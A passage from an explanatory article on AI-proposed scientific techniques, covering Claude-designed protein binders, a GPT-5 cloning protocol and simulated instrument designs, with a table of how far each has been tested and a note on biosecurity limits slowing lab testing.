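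According to Amodei, a team at Stanford University independently described a similar but distinct system. If several groups are finding such systems around the same time, Claude's search probably brought this discovery forward by months, or a few years at most.

### Proteins made to order

Claude has also designed binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target. Biologists sometimes use binders as research tools, to label or block a molecule, but drug companies want them mainly as medicines. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that, by Anthropic's figures, 40% of one model's designs for a protein called RBX1 worked. In an earlier competition, 3.7% of the designs from human entrants had worked. Competition entries vary widely in quality, so this doesn't show that Claude is ten times as good as an expert. In October 2026 Anthropic also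 published work on binders against scorpion venom.

These results are closer to using a technique than to inventing one. Chemists were already designing proteins by computer before Claude, and the 2024 chemistry prize honoured that work. In another test in eWeek's report, Claude interpreted raw data from a nuclear magnetic resonance machine in 23 minutes, which saves a chemist time but also relies on an existing instrument.

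### Where the work still needs people

The table sorts the cases by stage. "Tested" means that somebody tried the result with real equipment or materials.

| Case | Proposed by | Simulated | Tested | Useful to other laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector layouts | Search program, within a human template | Yes | No | Not yet |
| XLuminA microscopes | Search program, within a human template | Yes | No | Not yet |
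| Cloning protocol | GPT-5 | No | Yes, by people and partly by a robot | Not shown |
| ART | Claude, from existing data | No | First experiments, by people | Function unknown |
| Protein binders | Claude | Not reported | Yes | Not shown |

AI's proposals are already good enough to be worth testing, but AI has contributed least to building the tools. The two most ambitious instruments have only been simulated, while the cloning protocol got further because it needed only ordinary ingredients and a centrifuge. Krauss's cheap prototypes suggest that a tool can be both simple and important, so an AI may well invent a major technique in the form of a protocol before anyone builds a detector it designed.

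The empty last column is weak evidence against AI, because there has been little time to fill it. OpenAI published the cloning result in December 2025, and Anthropic announced ART in September 2026. Even optogenetics, which spread quickly, took two years to go from nerve cells in a dish to its first major finding. A convincing success would be a technique that an AI proposed and that laboratories with no ties to the AI's developer adopted because it worked better than their existing methods.

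Testing is also expensive, and Anthropic links this to AI's slower progress in the life sciences than in mathematics, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Safety rules add another delay. Anthropic blocked protein design on Claude Fable 5, at the time its most capable model, because the same skill could help someone make a biological weapon. It is setting up a programme to give vetted scientists access, but for now many of the biologists who could test the model's protein designs cannot request them.
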